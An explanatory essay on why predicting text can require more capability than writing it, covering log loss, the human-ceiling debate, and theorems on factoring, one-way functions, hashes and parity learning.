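# Why predicting text can demand more capability than producing it

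## Writing a text and predicting it are different tasks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, most of them by human writers. This training has only one aim, which is to make the model put as much probability as possible on what comes next in a document, given the part before it. The same program can also write, by drawing a next word from its own probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. ChatGPT and Claude both started as models of this kind, which their developers then trained further in other ways.

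An argument that became widely known in 2023 is that predicting a text can take more knowledge, computation or skill than writing it did. If this is right, training a model to predict documents written by people need not limit it to people's abilities. The argument depends on exactly how training scores a prediction.

### How training scores a prediction

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. In training, the model's log loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base 2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if that token had probability 1/2, two bits at 1/4, about ten bits at 1/1000, and zero if the model was certain of it. Confidence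 in the wrong token leads to a large loss, so when the next token is uncertain, the model does best to assign probabilities that reflect that uncertainty.

The losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the whole document. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

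loss of document x = −log₂ q(x₁) − log₂ q(x₂ | x₁) − log₂ q(x₃ | x₁x₂) − …

Here q stands for the model's probabilities. If the model gives three consecutive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it gives the whole sequence a probability of 1/64, and the total loss is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

These bits correspond to actual file sizes. Delétang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that a technique called arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a file compressor, and that the compressed file's size is the model's total loss on the text, apart from rounding. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) put the overhead at no more than two bits for a whole document in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. Lowering the loss therefore shrinks the file by about the same number of bits.

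### The loss that skill can remove and the loss that it cannot

Let D be the true distribution of documents, which gives the probability that the world, including its authors, produces each one. The average loss of a model q on documents from D splits into two parts.

expected loss = H(D) + KL(D‖q)

The loss on a document x is log₂ 1/q(x), which equals log₂ 1/D(x) + log₂ D(x)/q(x). Averaged over D, the first term is the entropy H(D) and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy measures how uncertain the text is to a reader who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on q, so it is also called the irreducible loss. The KL divergence is the excess loss, the number of extra bits that result from using q instead of D. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Both parts can be split further by token, so the loss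 at each position also has an irreducible part and an excess part.

Suppose an author flips a fair coin and writes down the result. The text before the word "heads" or "tails" contains no information about the toss, so the best possible prediction is one half for each, which gives a loss of one bit. A predictor that puts 0.9 on heads has a loss of 0.15 bits when heads comes up and 3.32 bits when tails does. Its average loss is 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 bits above the minimum. Training can remove that excess, but no predictor, however intelligent, can average less than one bit.

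Suppose the author writes "347 + 586 = 93" and is about to write the last digit. For simplicity, let each digit be one token. A predictor that has learned only that a digit comes next spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, for a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. One that has also learned that an odd number plus an even number is odd has five digits left and a loss of 2.32 bits. A predictor that adds 7 and 6 puts all its probability on "3" and has zero loss. The entropy at this position is zero because the earlier text determines the answer, so the first predictor's entire 3.32 bits are excess loss. (If the author made a mistake in one of every hundred sums, the irreducible loss would be about a tenth of a bit.) Because partial knowledge lowers the loss, training has something to improve at each stage on the way to real addition.

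Scott Alexander uses nearly the same example for the human case in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*: a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He uses it to distinguish the goal that shaped a system from the computation going on inside it. A model trained only to predict may, at this token, be doing arithmetic. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, the model studied had an internal feature that, when adding, became active for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and pushed the output towards numbers ending in 5. This is closer to a memorised table than to the method schools teach, but it gives the right last digit.

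Arora and Goyal note in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that nobody can tell how much of the loss on one word is inherent and how much is excess without asking humans. If people can guess the word, the loss is reducible. If they can't, the word may be random, or it may be the result of a calculation no person can do. The argument about a human ceiling depends on words of the second kind, which human guesses can't distinguish from random ones.

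### The case for a human ceiling, and the reply

In 2023 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could at most match human performance. Sutskever disputed that limit, saying that a model has to understand the reality that led to a token to predict it well, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write. He added that a model with this understanding might extrapolate how a person wiser than anyone who exists would behave.

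Cleo Nardo's post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which was circulating by mid-March 2023, lays out the argument for the ceiling and then rejects it. According to the argument, a model that perfectly imitated the people who write the internet would predict the internet as well as anything could, so training never rewards an ability that people lack. For example, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it doesn't appear in the text, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss without knowing it. The same goes for proofs that no mathematician has found.

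Silver and Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error), defend this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that imitating humans, in isolation, "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They argue that high-quality human text is running out and that existing text cannot contain new theorems and technologies. They add that a model trained on the thinking of some period inherits its mistakes. One trained on human reasoning from five thousand years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have needed experiments to learn better. Their argument is a forecast about what a real training run will extract from existing data. It differs from the claim in Nardo's sketch that the training objective itself has nothing left to reward once a model reaches human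 level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against that second claim in his April 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues that the intelligence this job demands isn't limited to that of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because some text is easy to produce but very hard to predict, such as a large number followed by its prime factors, or the output of a scrambling function followed by the input.

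These examples reflect a general difference between generating a realistic text and predicting a particular one. Anybody can realistically continue a diary entry that begins "Today I had lunch with", since any plausible name will do. Log loss, however, scores a model by the probability it gave to the name this diarist wrote that day. Yudkowsky compares language models with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network can produce whatever is easiest for it, as long as it passes as real, whereas a language model in training has to predict the text it is given.

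Writing and predicting differ most when the generator composes the whole text. A generator that must continue someone else's prefix, and is judged on the fit, loses most of its freedom. To complete a list of factors for a number it did not pick, for example, it has to factor that number. An author's advantage therefore comes more from deciding things in a convenient order than from writing itself. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) makes the same point formally. If computation is unlimited, modelling whole documents and modelling next tokens are the same task, because each set of probabilities determines the other. The tasks differ when computation is limited, because a program may be able to generate a document quickly by working in its own order, while no fast program can predict the same document from left to right.

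If there are tokens on which every human reader would have excess loss, the objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level, and the ceiling in Nardo's sketch no longer applies. Training may still not find that improvement, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will obviously not learn to factor large numbers. One later reviewer of his post complained that the argument is about the training task, while the title is about what the models are. That seems right, and Alexander describes the same gap between goal and inner computation. Yudkowsky's further statement that the task is harder than being a human started a separate dispute. The same reviewer called the question academic by 2024, because developers by then also trained their models on synthetic data and human feedback. But those methods start from a base model, so what that model can learn from prediction alone still matters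 for everything built on top of it.

### What the author has and the page does not show

Nardo is right that a perfect copy of the author, in the author's situation, would predict the text as well as anything could. But the predictor has only the prefix. The author's private state is whatever the author had beyond the prefix, such as a plan, a secret number, a look at the coin, or an afternoon of work. In the sum, the private state doesn't help, because everything the answer depends on is on the page. In the coin flip, the private state contains the whole answer, none of which appears in the prefix. Most of the interesting cases lie between these two, where the prefix gives some evidence about the private state and a good enough reasoner could infer it.

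A toy machine shows how much more memory it can take to predict a text than to write it. The machine has a switch, which is off at the start, and it flips a fair coin at every step. While the switch is off, the machine always prints 1, and heads turns the switch on. While the switch is on, tails makes it print 1, and heads makes it print 0 and turns the switch off again. The machine needs only one bit of memory, for the position of the switch. A predictor sees only the printed digits. After a 0, the switch must be off, so the next digit is 1. After a 0 and a single 1, the switch is on with probability 1/2, so the chance that the next digit is 0 is 1/4. After two 1s the chance is 1/3, after three it is 3/8, and it keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it. A perfect predictor therefore has to count the 1s since the last 0 to work out the probability, and because there can be any number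 of them, no fixed amount of memory is enough.

The minimum memory needed to predict a random process optimally is never less than the minimum needed to generate it (*Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories*, 2024). Any machine that predicts perfectly can also generate, by sampling from its own predictions, but a machine that generates cannot always predict perfectly. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) worked out the smallest generator for every two-symbol process in which the next symbol depends only on the last. They found the gap between the two memories widest when the process was close to a series of independent draws. However, the inequality concerns perfect prediction, which may be only slightly better than imperfect prediction. In the toy machine, a predictor that stops counting at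 ten loses only a tiny fraction of a bit.

In other cases, the gap between generating a text and predicting it is large. Mazor and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, a fast program can generate texts on which every fast next-token predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and modern encryption depends on them.

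A predictor can need more than the author in three respects, and training affects each differently. One is information about the world. A scientist writing a results section has already run the experiment, and a reporter has seen what happened. The predictor needs a theory good enough to infer what they saw. As a commenter on Nardo's post noted, if people could predict results sections, they would not have needed to run the experiments. Some of the prediction loss is irreducible because some events are random. The rest falls as the predictor learns more about the world, and it can keep falling after the predictor knows more than the writer did.

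Prediction can also require doing the computation in less time. People can spend hours or days writing and revising a text that takes a minute to read. A base model has a fixed amount of computation for each token, one forward pass, plus whatever it worked out while reading the earlier tokens. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle that a person can take an hour to write and that the model has to predict on the fly, in a couple of hundred serial steps. If the earlier lines nearly force the next token, its entropy is low, but the model's excess loss can still be large because the search that found the line does not fit into one pass. More training helps only if the network can find a shortcut or store the result in advance.

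The last is knowledge of the author. People can make choices and mistakes without understanding why. To predict a person's next word or error, a model has to infer from the prefix who is writing and what that person tends to do. Yudkowsky stresses that predicting an error differs from being prone to it, since someone who knows you well enough to predict your next mistake need not make such mistakes themselves. A careful reader can learn little about a stranger from the first line of a letter, but by the tenth page can predict many of the writer's choices, though never those made at random.

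## A number followed by its prime factors

The clearest of Yudkowsky's examples is a line of text that gives a large number and then its prime factors. To produce such a line, a computer can test random numbers until it finds two primes, multiply them, and print the product followed by the primes, smaller one first. This takes well under a second. A predictor reads the line from the left, so after the product it has to find the smaller prime, which amounts to factoring the product. Nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer when both primes are large, and RSA encryption relies on that difficulty.

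### Counting the bits

Suppose both primes have 512 binary digits, so each lies between 2⁵¹¹ and 2⁵¹² and has 154 or 155 decimal digits. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime. Near 2⁵¹² that is about one in 355, so there are about 2⁵¹¹/355 primes to choose from. The base-2 logarithm of this count is 511 − 8.5, so a random choice of one such prime has an entropy of 502.5 bits, and two independent choices have 1,005. Printing the smaller prime first removes one bit, because the line no longer shows which prime the author drew first, so the whole line has an entropy of about 1,004 bits. Putting the product first or last doesn't change this, since the product and the primes determine each other.

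Suppose the author prints the primes first and the product last. The primes can't be predicted in advance, so even the best predictor loses about 502 bits on each. It then multiplies them and predicts every digit of the product with certainty, for a total loss of about 1,004 bits, the minimum. Reaching this minimum requires putting probability only on primes, which is feasible. For most of a prime's digits, all continuations are almost equally likely, and near the end a program can list the possible endings and test each one for primality.

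If the product comes first, a predictor with unlimited computation loses all 1,004 bits on the product and none on the primes. A predictor that can multiply and divide but not factor does much worse. The digits of the product look almost random to it, so it loses about 1,023 bits on them. It can use the size of the product to work out a range for the smaller prime, which reduces its loss there by about two bits, to about 501. It then divides the product by the smaller prime to get the larger one, on which it loses nothing.

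| Order on the page | Part of the line | Loss of a perfect predictor (bits) | Loss of a predictor that cannot factor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product last | smaller prime | 502 | 502 |
| | larger prime | 502 | 502 |
| | product | 0 | 0 |
| | whole line | 1,004 | 1,004 |
| Product first | product | 1,004 | 1,023 |
| | smaller prime | 0 | 501 |
| | larger prime | 0 | 0 |
| | whole line | 1,004 | 1,524 |

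Nearly all of the extra 520 bits of loss fall on the smaller prime, where the irreducible loss is zero, at about 3.3 bits per decimal digit.

In the addition example, a predictor that used only the rule for odd and even numbers had a lower loss than one that used no rules. Partial knowledge like this helps very little with factoring. The last digit of the product, for instance, rules out some pairs of last digits for the two primes, but it leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9 equally likely for the smaller one. The one large intermediate step is a fast algorithm, found by the cryptographer Don Coppersmith in 1996, that recovers a prime factor from the product and the leading half of the factor's digits. A predictor that contained this algorithm would lose about 250 bits on the first half of the smaller prime and nothing on the second half. No known fast method brings the loss on the primes much below 250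 bits.

### From factoring to every one-way function

Cao and Vempala turn the example into a theorem in an appendix to their paper. Their texts have the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", padded with spaces to n characters, where p₁ and p₂ are random primes of n/4 digits. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They assume that every such algorithm factors these products at most 1% of the time once n is large enough, which is a weaker assumption than cryptographers usually make. A polynomial-time program can produce these texts with exactly the right probabilities by choosing the primes first. But for any polynomial-time next-token model, there is a length beyond which the statistical distance between its texts and the true ones is at least 0.99. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two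 distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same text.

The proof prompts the model with "The prime factors of m are" for a number m that someone wants to factor. If the model's texts resembled the true ones more closely than the theorem allows, then for more than 1% of random products it would sometimes give the correct factors. A program could draw many completions, check each by multiplication, and keep a correct one, which would contradict the assumption that factoring is hard. This limit is compatible with the paper's main theorem, a positive result about what next-token training achieves, because the main theorem allows the model a running time exponential in the length of text that a test examines.

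The obstacle does not depend on factoring, which may turn out to be easy and which a large quantum computer could do quickly. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, credit the factoring example to a 2023 observation by Wu and extend it to every one-way function f. An author draws a random X, computes f(X), and prints f(X) followed by X. In the factoring example, X is a pair of primes and f multiplies them. To fill in a matching X after reading f(X), a program would have to invert f, which by definition no efficient program can do on typical outputs. If the author prints X before f(X), the text is easy to produce and to predict.

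Their proof covers what they call sequential samplers. Each is a chain of circuits, one for each token, in which every circuit reads the text so far and draws the next token. The circuits may have any architecture and depth, as long as their size is polynomial in the length of the text. The result holds however the circuits are found, so more data or longer training cannot overcome it. Even someone who knew the true distribution perfectly could not build an efficient sequential sampler for it.

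### How much a fast predictor must lose

A large statistical distance shows that a model fails, but it does not give the excess loss in bits. Mazor and colleagues give a lower bound on that loss for a related text, which they build with a pseudorandom generator. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from random bits. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. The text's author draws a seed of n bits, stretches it to 2n bits, and prints the long string followed by the seed. The text is 3n bits long, but its entropy is only n bits because the seed determines all of it. For any small ε > 0 and large enough n, every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits on this text, which is close to a third of the text's length.

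The proof turns a good predictor into a detector for the generator's output. The probabilities that a predictor gives to all strings of 2n bits add up to one, so they average 2⁻²ⁿ, and at most one random string in 2ᶜ can receive 2ᶜ times the average or more. If a predictor had an excess loss below (1 − ε)n, its average loss on the generator's output would be below (2 − ε)n bits, so it would have to give at least about ε/2 of those outputs a probability above this threshold. With a large enough c, the share of random strings above the threshold is smaller than that. A program that checked whether a string's probability exceeded the threshold could then tell the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the definition of the generator.

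The excess that this proof counts arises before the seed appears, on bits that no human reader or practical test could tell from pure noise. In the line with the prime factors, most of the excess falls on the answer. Pseudoentropy covers both cases. A random variable has pseudoentropy of at least k bits if no fast program can distinguish it from some variable whose true entropy is k bits. For text, we add up, over all positions, how much entropy each token can appear to have to a fast program given the real text before it. If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into 10,000 bits, the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, but its next-bit pseudoentropy, in the idealised sense of the definition, is 10,000 bits.

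Vadhan and Zheng (2012) discovered how pseudoentropy relates to prediction. Arnon and colleagues give a precise version for sequential samplers, in which an efficient sampler that works from the prefix alone can achieve a small excess loss if and only if the text's pseudoentropy is close to its entropy. Mazor and colleagues state the same relation for predictors of binary text. The pseudoentropy exceeds the entropy by at least δ bits if and only if no efficient predictor has an excess loss noticeably below δ.

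The lowest loss a predictor with limited computation can reach is therefore the pseudoentropy of the text, which can be far above the entropy. The theorem concerns families of ever longer texts, so it gives no figure for the line with two 512-bit primes. Using Coppersmith's algorithm, a fast predictor could reduce the loss on that line to about 1,280 bits, and nobody has proved how much lower a fast predictor could go. Some of the excess loss that no human reader could remove therefore can't be removed by any real predictor either.

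### What the author's memory is worth

Whoever writes the factoring line remembers the primes while printing the product. Arnon and colleagues study samplers that pass k bits of such private memory from one token to the next. They show that a sampler without private memory can closely imitate one of these if it is larger by a factor of about 2ᵏ, times a polynomial in the length of the text, the number of possible tokens and the accuracy.

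To choose each token, the stateless sampler imitates the author by replaying the author's steps from the first token. It runs the first step many times and keeps the private states from the runs that produced the token actually on the page. It then runs the second step many times from states drawn from that collection, again keeps the states that fit the page, and continues this way up to the current position. How often a private state appears in the final collection roughly reflects how likely it is given the text so far. The sampler picks one and takes the author's next step from there. The number of runs at each step has to grow in proportion to the number of possible states, 2ᵏ.

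The toy machine with the switch has one bit of private state, so a predictor has only two possibilities to track. An author whose hidden plan is a choice among a thousand options has about ten bits, and a predictor can still consider every option. The paper concludes that removing private state increases computation by only a polynomial factor as long as k, the number of private bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. With a single hidden 512-bit prime, k is about 500, and replaying every possibility is not feasible.

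It is less clear whether the factor 2ᵏ is necessary. Intuition suggests that it is, because a sampler that stores a k-bit seed can easily run a pseudorandom generator, while a predictor that has to recover the seed from the output seems to need to search through all the seeds. The paper proves a narrower result, that estimating an unknown distribution over private states to within a quarter of a bit takes at least 3 · 2ᵏ⁻³ independent samples. A cleverer predictor could look inside the author's program instead of only sampling from it, which helps with factoring. The best known algorithms would factor a 1,024-bit product in about 2⁸⁰ steps, far fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ but still far too many for a predictor that must produce the next digit.

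Ordinary language models have no private state in this sense. A transformer, the standard network behind them, stores intermediate results from earlier tokens, but the visible text fully determines those results. If such a model writes a product and then its factors, with no hidden working, it has to factor its own number or choose one whose factors it has memorised. A reasoning model can avoid this when it writes its own line, because it can choose the primes in its hidden working, which serves as private state, and then print the product. If another author chose the number, hidden working gives the model more time to compute, but it still has to factor the number.

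Impagliazzo and Levin proved the converse in 1990. They showed that if someone could invert every efficiently computable function on typical outputs, then a fast program could continue, token by token, any kind of text that a fast program can write. The program that writes the text turns random choices into text, so a predictor could invert it to recover random choices that lead to the visible prefix, then run it on those choices to see what comes next. Mazor and colleagues use a similar 1989 theorem of Impagliazzo and Luby to show that if not even weak one-way functions exist, efficient predictors could come as close as desired to the true probabilities of any binary text that a fast program can write. Whether text can be easy to write but infeasible to predict thus depends on whether one-way functions exist. Arnon and colleagues call the hypothesis that none exist unreasonable, though they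 add that there may be surprises.

### Writing in another order

The difficulty comes from the order of the text, so a model that could write in a different order might avoid it. The Insertion Transformer (Stern et al., 2019) can place a new token anywhere in the text it has written so far. Such a model can easily produce the factoring line by writing the primes first and then inserting their product in front of them. The same method works for f(X) followed by X, where f is any one-way function.

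Writing these pairs from right to left would work as well as insertion. The output of a pseudorandom generator is harder, because no fixed order makes it easy to produce without private state. Arnon and colleagues nevertheless show that, if one-way functions exist, there are generators whose output an insertion-based sampler can produce without private state. Their construction relies on choosing the insertion positions at random. However, under a stronger assumption about how hard some functions are to invert, they also construct a text that a fast program can write but no efficient stateless insertion sampler can. That construction uses an alphabet whose symbols get longer as the text does, and they do not know whether this is necessary.

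None of this makes the original prediction problem easier, because in the training text the product comes before the factors the model has to predict.

The order of the text also limits the familiar idea that predicting text well is the same as compressing it well. A good predictor always gives a good compressor, but the reverse isn't always true. A program can compress the factoring line perfectly by storing only the two primes and multiplying them to recover the product. In the generator example of Mazor and colleagues, the compressed file is just the seed, and its n bits are the shortest possible average length, yet no efficient next-token predictor gets its loss close to n.

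Any efficient compressor that preserves order, which the paper calls monotone, can be converted into an efficient predictor. Under a monotone compressor, if one text comes before another in alphabetical order, its compressed file also comes first. Texts that begin with the same prefix are next to each other in alphabetical order, so their files are too. A program can find the two ends of that block of files by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The length of the block gives the probability of the prefix, and comparing it with the length of the block for the prefix plus one more token gives the probability of that token. The predictor's loss is no greater than the average length of the compressed file.

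Storing the primes in place of the product ruins this order. The lines are then sorted by their smaller prime, so lines whose products share their first hundred digits are scattered throughout the list, and no quick search can collect them. Mazor and colleagues think the same fact helps explain why, in experiments, language models make excellent compressors but attempts to turn ordinary compression programs into language models have given weak results.

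The smallest compressed file that a fast program can make and unpack may therefore reflect how the author produced the text, while the loss of a next-token predictor reflects only what the predictor can work out from left to right.

### When finished texts are easy to check

Anyone who has the whole factoring line can quickly compute its true probability by checking that both factors are prime and multiply to give the first number. If they do, the probability is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁴, and otherwise it is zero. The only hard part is splitting this probability into next-token probabilities from left to right.

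Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a general result about texts of this kind using the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but no known method finds one quickly for every formula. They construct a distribution in which the probability of each finished text is easy to compute, but one particular next-symbol probability is enough to tell whether a given formula can be satisfied. A model that computed all the next-symbol probabilities efficiently would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently. A standard conjecture holds that this is impossible, even with a polynomial amount of stored advice. If the conjecture is true, no efficient model whose size grows only polynomially with the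 length of the text can compute all these probabilities, however much computation and data went into training it.

Lin and colleagues assume more about the model than Arnon and colleagues do. Lin and colleagues' model has to compute the probability of each next symbol, whereas a sequential sampler only has to draw a symbol with the right frequency, which can be easier. For example, a reasoning model that writes out working before each answer can draw an answer, but computing that answer's probability would require adding up the probabilities of all the possible workings that lead to it. An impossibility result for samplers therefore rules out more machines. The difference hardly matters for a base model, since log loss needs a probability for every token and the network computes one.

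The difference in the kind of hardness matters more when comparing authors with predictors. Lin and colleagues show that the worst cases are hard, but typical texts may not be. They also require only that a finished text be easy to score, which can be true even if nobody can write it quickly. One-way functions give large numbers of hard cases, and the author can produce each one with little effort.

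The paper lists three ways around the problem, each with a drawback. Energy-based models score whole texts, so they cannot easily generate them. Latent-variable models make hidden choices first, as someone writing the factoring line does by choosing the primes, but scoring a given text then takes a lot of computation. Lookup models store the answers in advance and become enormous, and one for the factoring line would need about 2¹⁰⁰⁴ entries.

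*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) takes a fourth approach, starting from the same result and training a transformer to predict the next word after examining several continuations that a simpler model drafted. This can help when a few drafts are likely to include something close to the right continuation. But after a 1,024-bit product, the chance that any draft contains the right prime is negligible.

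### What the theorems imply about trained models

These results compare two tasks and do not describe what a trained model has learned. They predict that efficient models will fail on the texts they construct. A language model that reads a product of two 512-bit primes will lose hundreds of bits on the factors, as a human reader would, and so will a larger model from the same kind of training. The theorems are therefore not evidence that language models will become better than people at factoring. They do undercut the ceiling argument in Nardo's sketch, since a text can be easy to write but infeasible to predict.

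The theorems are also asymptotic. They hold beyond some length that the proofs do not specify, so they imply nothing about a particular model's predictions for a particular number. Cao and Vempala introduce the subject with the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person with a pencil can multiply two six-digit numbers in a few minutes, but factoring a number of this size by trial division can mean testing about 20,000 primes. That would take the person weeks, though a computer can do it in a fraction of a second. A predictor that cannot factor still has excess loss on such a line. A machine could easily do the calculation that would remove this loss, but none of these theorems addresses whether training could find it.

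## A text and its hash, in either order

Yudkowsky's second example, from cryptography, is the output of a scrambling function followed by the input. If the input comes first, any computer can quickly calculate the output, but a language model probably can't learn to do so by predicting text.

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of almost any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a function specified in the US federal *Secure Hash Standard* (NIST, 2015), always gives 256 bits, usually printed as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives a digest that looks unrelated. According to the standard, it is infeasible to find a message that has a given digest, or two messages that share one. Software publishers print digests beside their downloads so that users can check that nobody has altered a file.

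Suppose an author picks ten words at random from a list of 1,024. Each word carries 10 bits, so the text has 100 bits of entropy. The author prints the text and its SHA-256 digest on one line, in either order. A perfect predictor loses 100 bits on the line in both orders, because the text determines the digest and, with so few possible texts, the digest almost certainly determines the text. The order greatly affects the loss of a predictor that can compute SHA-256 but not invert it.

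| Order on the page | Part of the line | Loss of a perfect predictor (bits) | Loss if it can compute SHA-256 but not invert it (bits) | Loss if it can do neither (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash first | digest | 100 | 256 | 256 |
| | words | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Text first | words | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | digest | 0 | 0 | 256 |

### Hash first: guessing is the only known way

After reading a digest, a predictor can only propose texts, hash each one and look for a match. In the ten-word example, it could wait until one word is left, hash all 1,024 possible endings and avoid the last 10 bits of loss. Avoiding the last 40 bits would take about a trillion hashes, and each further bit doubles the work. The theorems on one-way functions rely on the same barrier, although nobody has proved that SHA-256 is one-way. With longer texts, many texts also share each digest. If a page has 2,000 bits of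 entropy, its digest can remove at most 256 of them, so even a perfect predictor loses about 1,744 bits on the page.

Guessing the text behind a hash works when the text is short or common. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) describes a way to share copyrighted books as sequences of hashed words. Hashing each word with SHA-256 alone would not protect the books, because anyone can hash every word of a language in advance and look up the results. The method therefore shortens each digest so that several words share it and a reader can't tell which one the book contains.

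A model may also have memorised the answer, so a correct text after a digest is weak evidence that the model inverted the hash. The easy questions in a benchmark from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) ask for MD5 and SHA-1 digests of well-known strings such as "hello", because a model may have seen them in training. The hard questions use five simpler hash functions with altered constants, so that no model could recall the outputs. *The Token Games* (2026) describes a puzzle contest between models in which GPT-5.5 posed a problem that seemed to require trying up to 2³² inputs to SHA-256. Claude Opus 4.7 solved it by recalling a number from the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, which the puzzle had disguised.

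SHA-256 may have a weakness that would make it easier to invert, but finding one would be a research project. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview spent 60 hours searching for new attacks on ciphers, a related kind of cryptography, at an estimated cost of about $100,000. A base model has one forward pass to predict the first word after a digest.

### Text first: 64 rounds and no paper

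When the text comes first, predicting its hash only requires running SHA-256 forward. SHA-256 pads the text to a multiple of 512 bits and processes it in 512-bit blocks. For each block, it runs 64 rounds on eight 32-bit words. Each round uses additions and bit operations to compute two new words from the current eight, a constant and a piece of the text. The new words replace two old ones, and the other six shift along. After the last round, SHA-256 adds the starting values to the eight words, and for a one-block text the result is the digest. A patient person could hash a one-block text on paper in a day or two.

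*Instruction Sequence Expressions for the Secure Hash Algorithm SHA-256* (2013) shows that, for texts of a fixed length, the whole computation can also be written as a finite list of simple instructions, executed once from beginning to end. A large enough network could carry out the same steps, so there are weights that predict these digests perfectly.

A base model has nowhere to write the intermediate results, because it has to give probabilities for the first character of the digest immediately after the text. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, at this token or earlier ones. A long text before the digest gives the network more room to work in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that depend on one another. A network with about 100 layers would have to complete two rounds of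 SHA-256 in every three layers.

If training produced a network that did the first 60 rounds perfectly and then stopped, its loss on the digest would still be about 256 bits. Each round makes only two new words, so all eight words of the digest come from the last four rounds. The 61st round completes two of them, which account for 64 bits of that loss, and the first word of the digest isn't complete until the 64th round. A small mistake raises the loss just as much, because one wrong bit in round 20 spreads through the later rounds until the digest looks unrelated to the right one.

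The loss does fall gradually in one way, as the network gets the entire calculation right on a larger share of texts. If it gets the digest right for 1% of texts and can't distinguish them from the rest, it does best to put 1% of its probability on its own answer and spread the rest evenly over all digests. This saves about 2.5 bits per text on average. At one text in a million, the saving is about 0.0002 bits. But even that saving requires the network to do all 64 rounds correctly on some texts.

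In the sum from the first section, learning that the last digit was odd saved one bit, and Coppersmith's method gave a predictor half of a prime factor. No known partial method gives a comparable saving for the hash. Training uses gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If a network that does ten rounds has the same loss as one that does none, gradient descent does not favor keeping the ten rounds or adding an eleventh. Training can therefore fail to find the calculation that would remove the loss, even when that calculation is short, public and within the network's capacity.

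### The parity of a hidden subset

Researchers have worked out how little the gradient reveals in a simpler problem of this kind, called parity. An author secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of d bits, then writes random strings, each followed by "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in the chosen positions. The examples are very easy to write, and the rule is easy to learn from them with the right method. Each example gives one linear equation about the hidden subset, so slightly more than d examples usually determine it, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. A perfect predictor's total loss on the labels would be about d bits, with no further loss once the examples had determined the subset.

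Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient contains almost no information about which subset the author chose. Under a squared loss, the subset affects a weight's gradient only through a correlation, which is the average, over all strings, of the label times the sensitivity of the network's output to that weight. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of any one quantity with all 2ᵈ rules therefore add up to at most the average square of that quantity. For a rule chosen at random, the squared correlation is on average at most 1/2ᵈ of that average square.

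For d = 30 that share is about one in a billion, so random noise from a finite batch would hide the signal in any single training step unless the batch contained on the order of a billion examples. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network doesn't help. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any parity rule. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

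The theory goes back to Michael Kearns's work on statistical queries in the 1990s. A statistical-query algorithm can query only approximate averages of quantities over all examples, not individual examples, and no such algorithm can learn parities efficiently. Gradient descent with approximate gradients is such an algorithm, but Gaussian elimination isn't, because it uses the exact examples.

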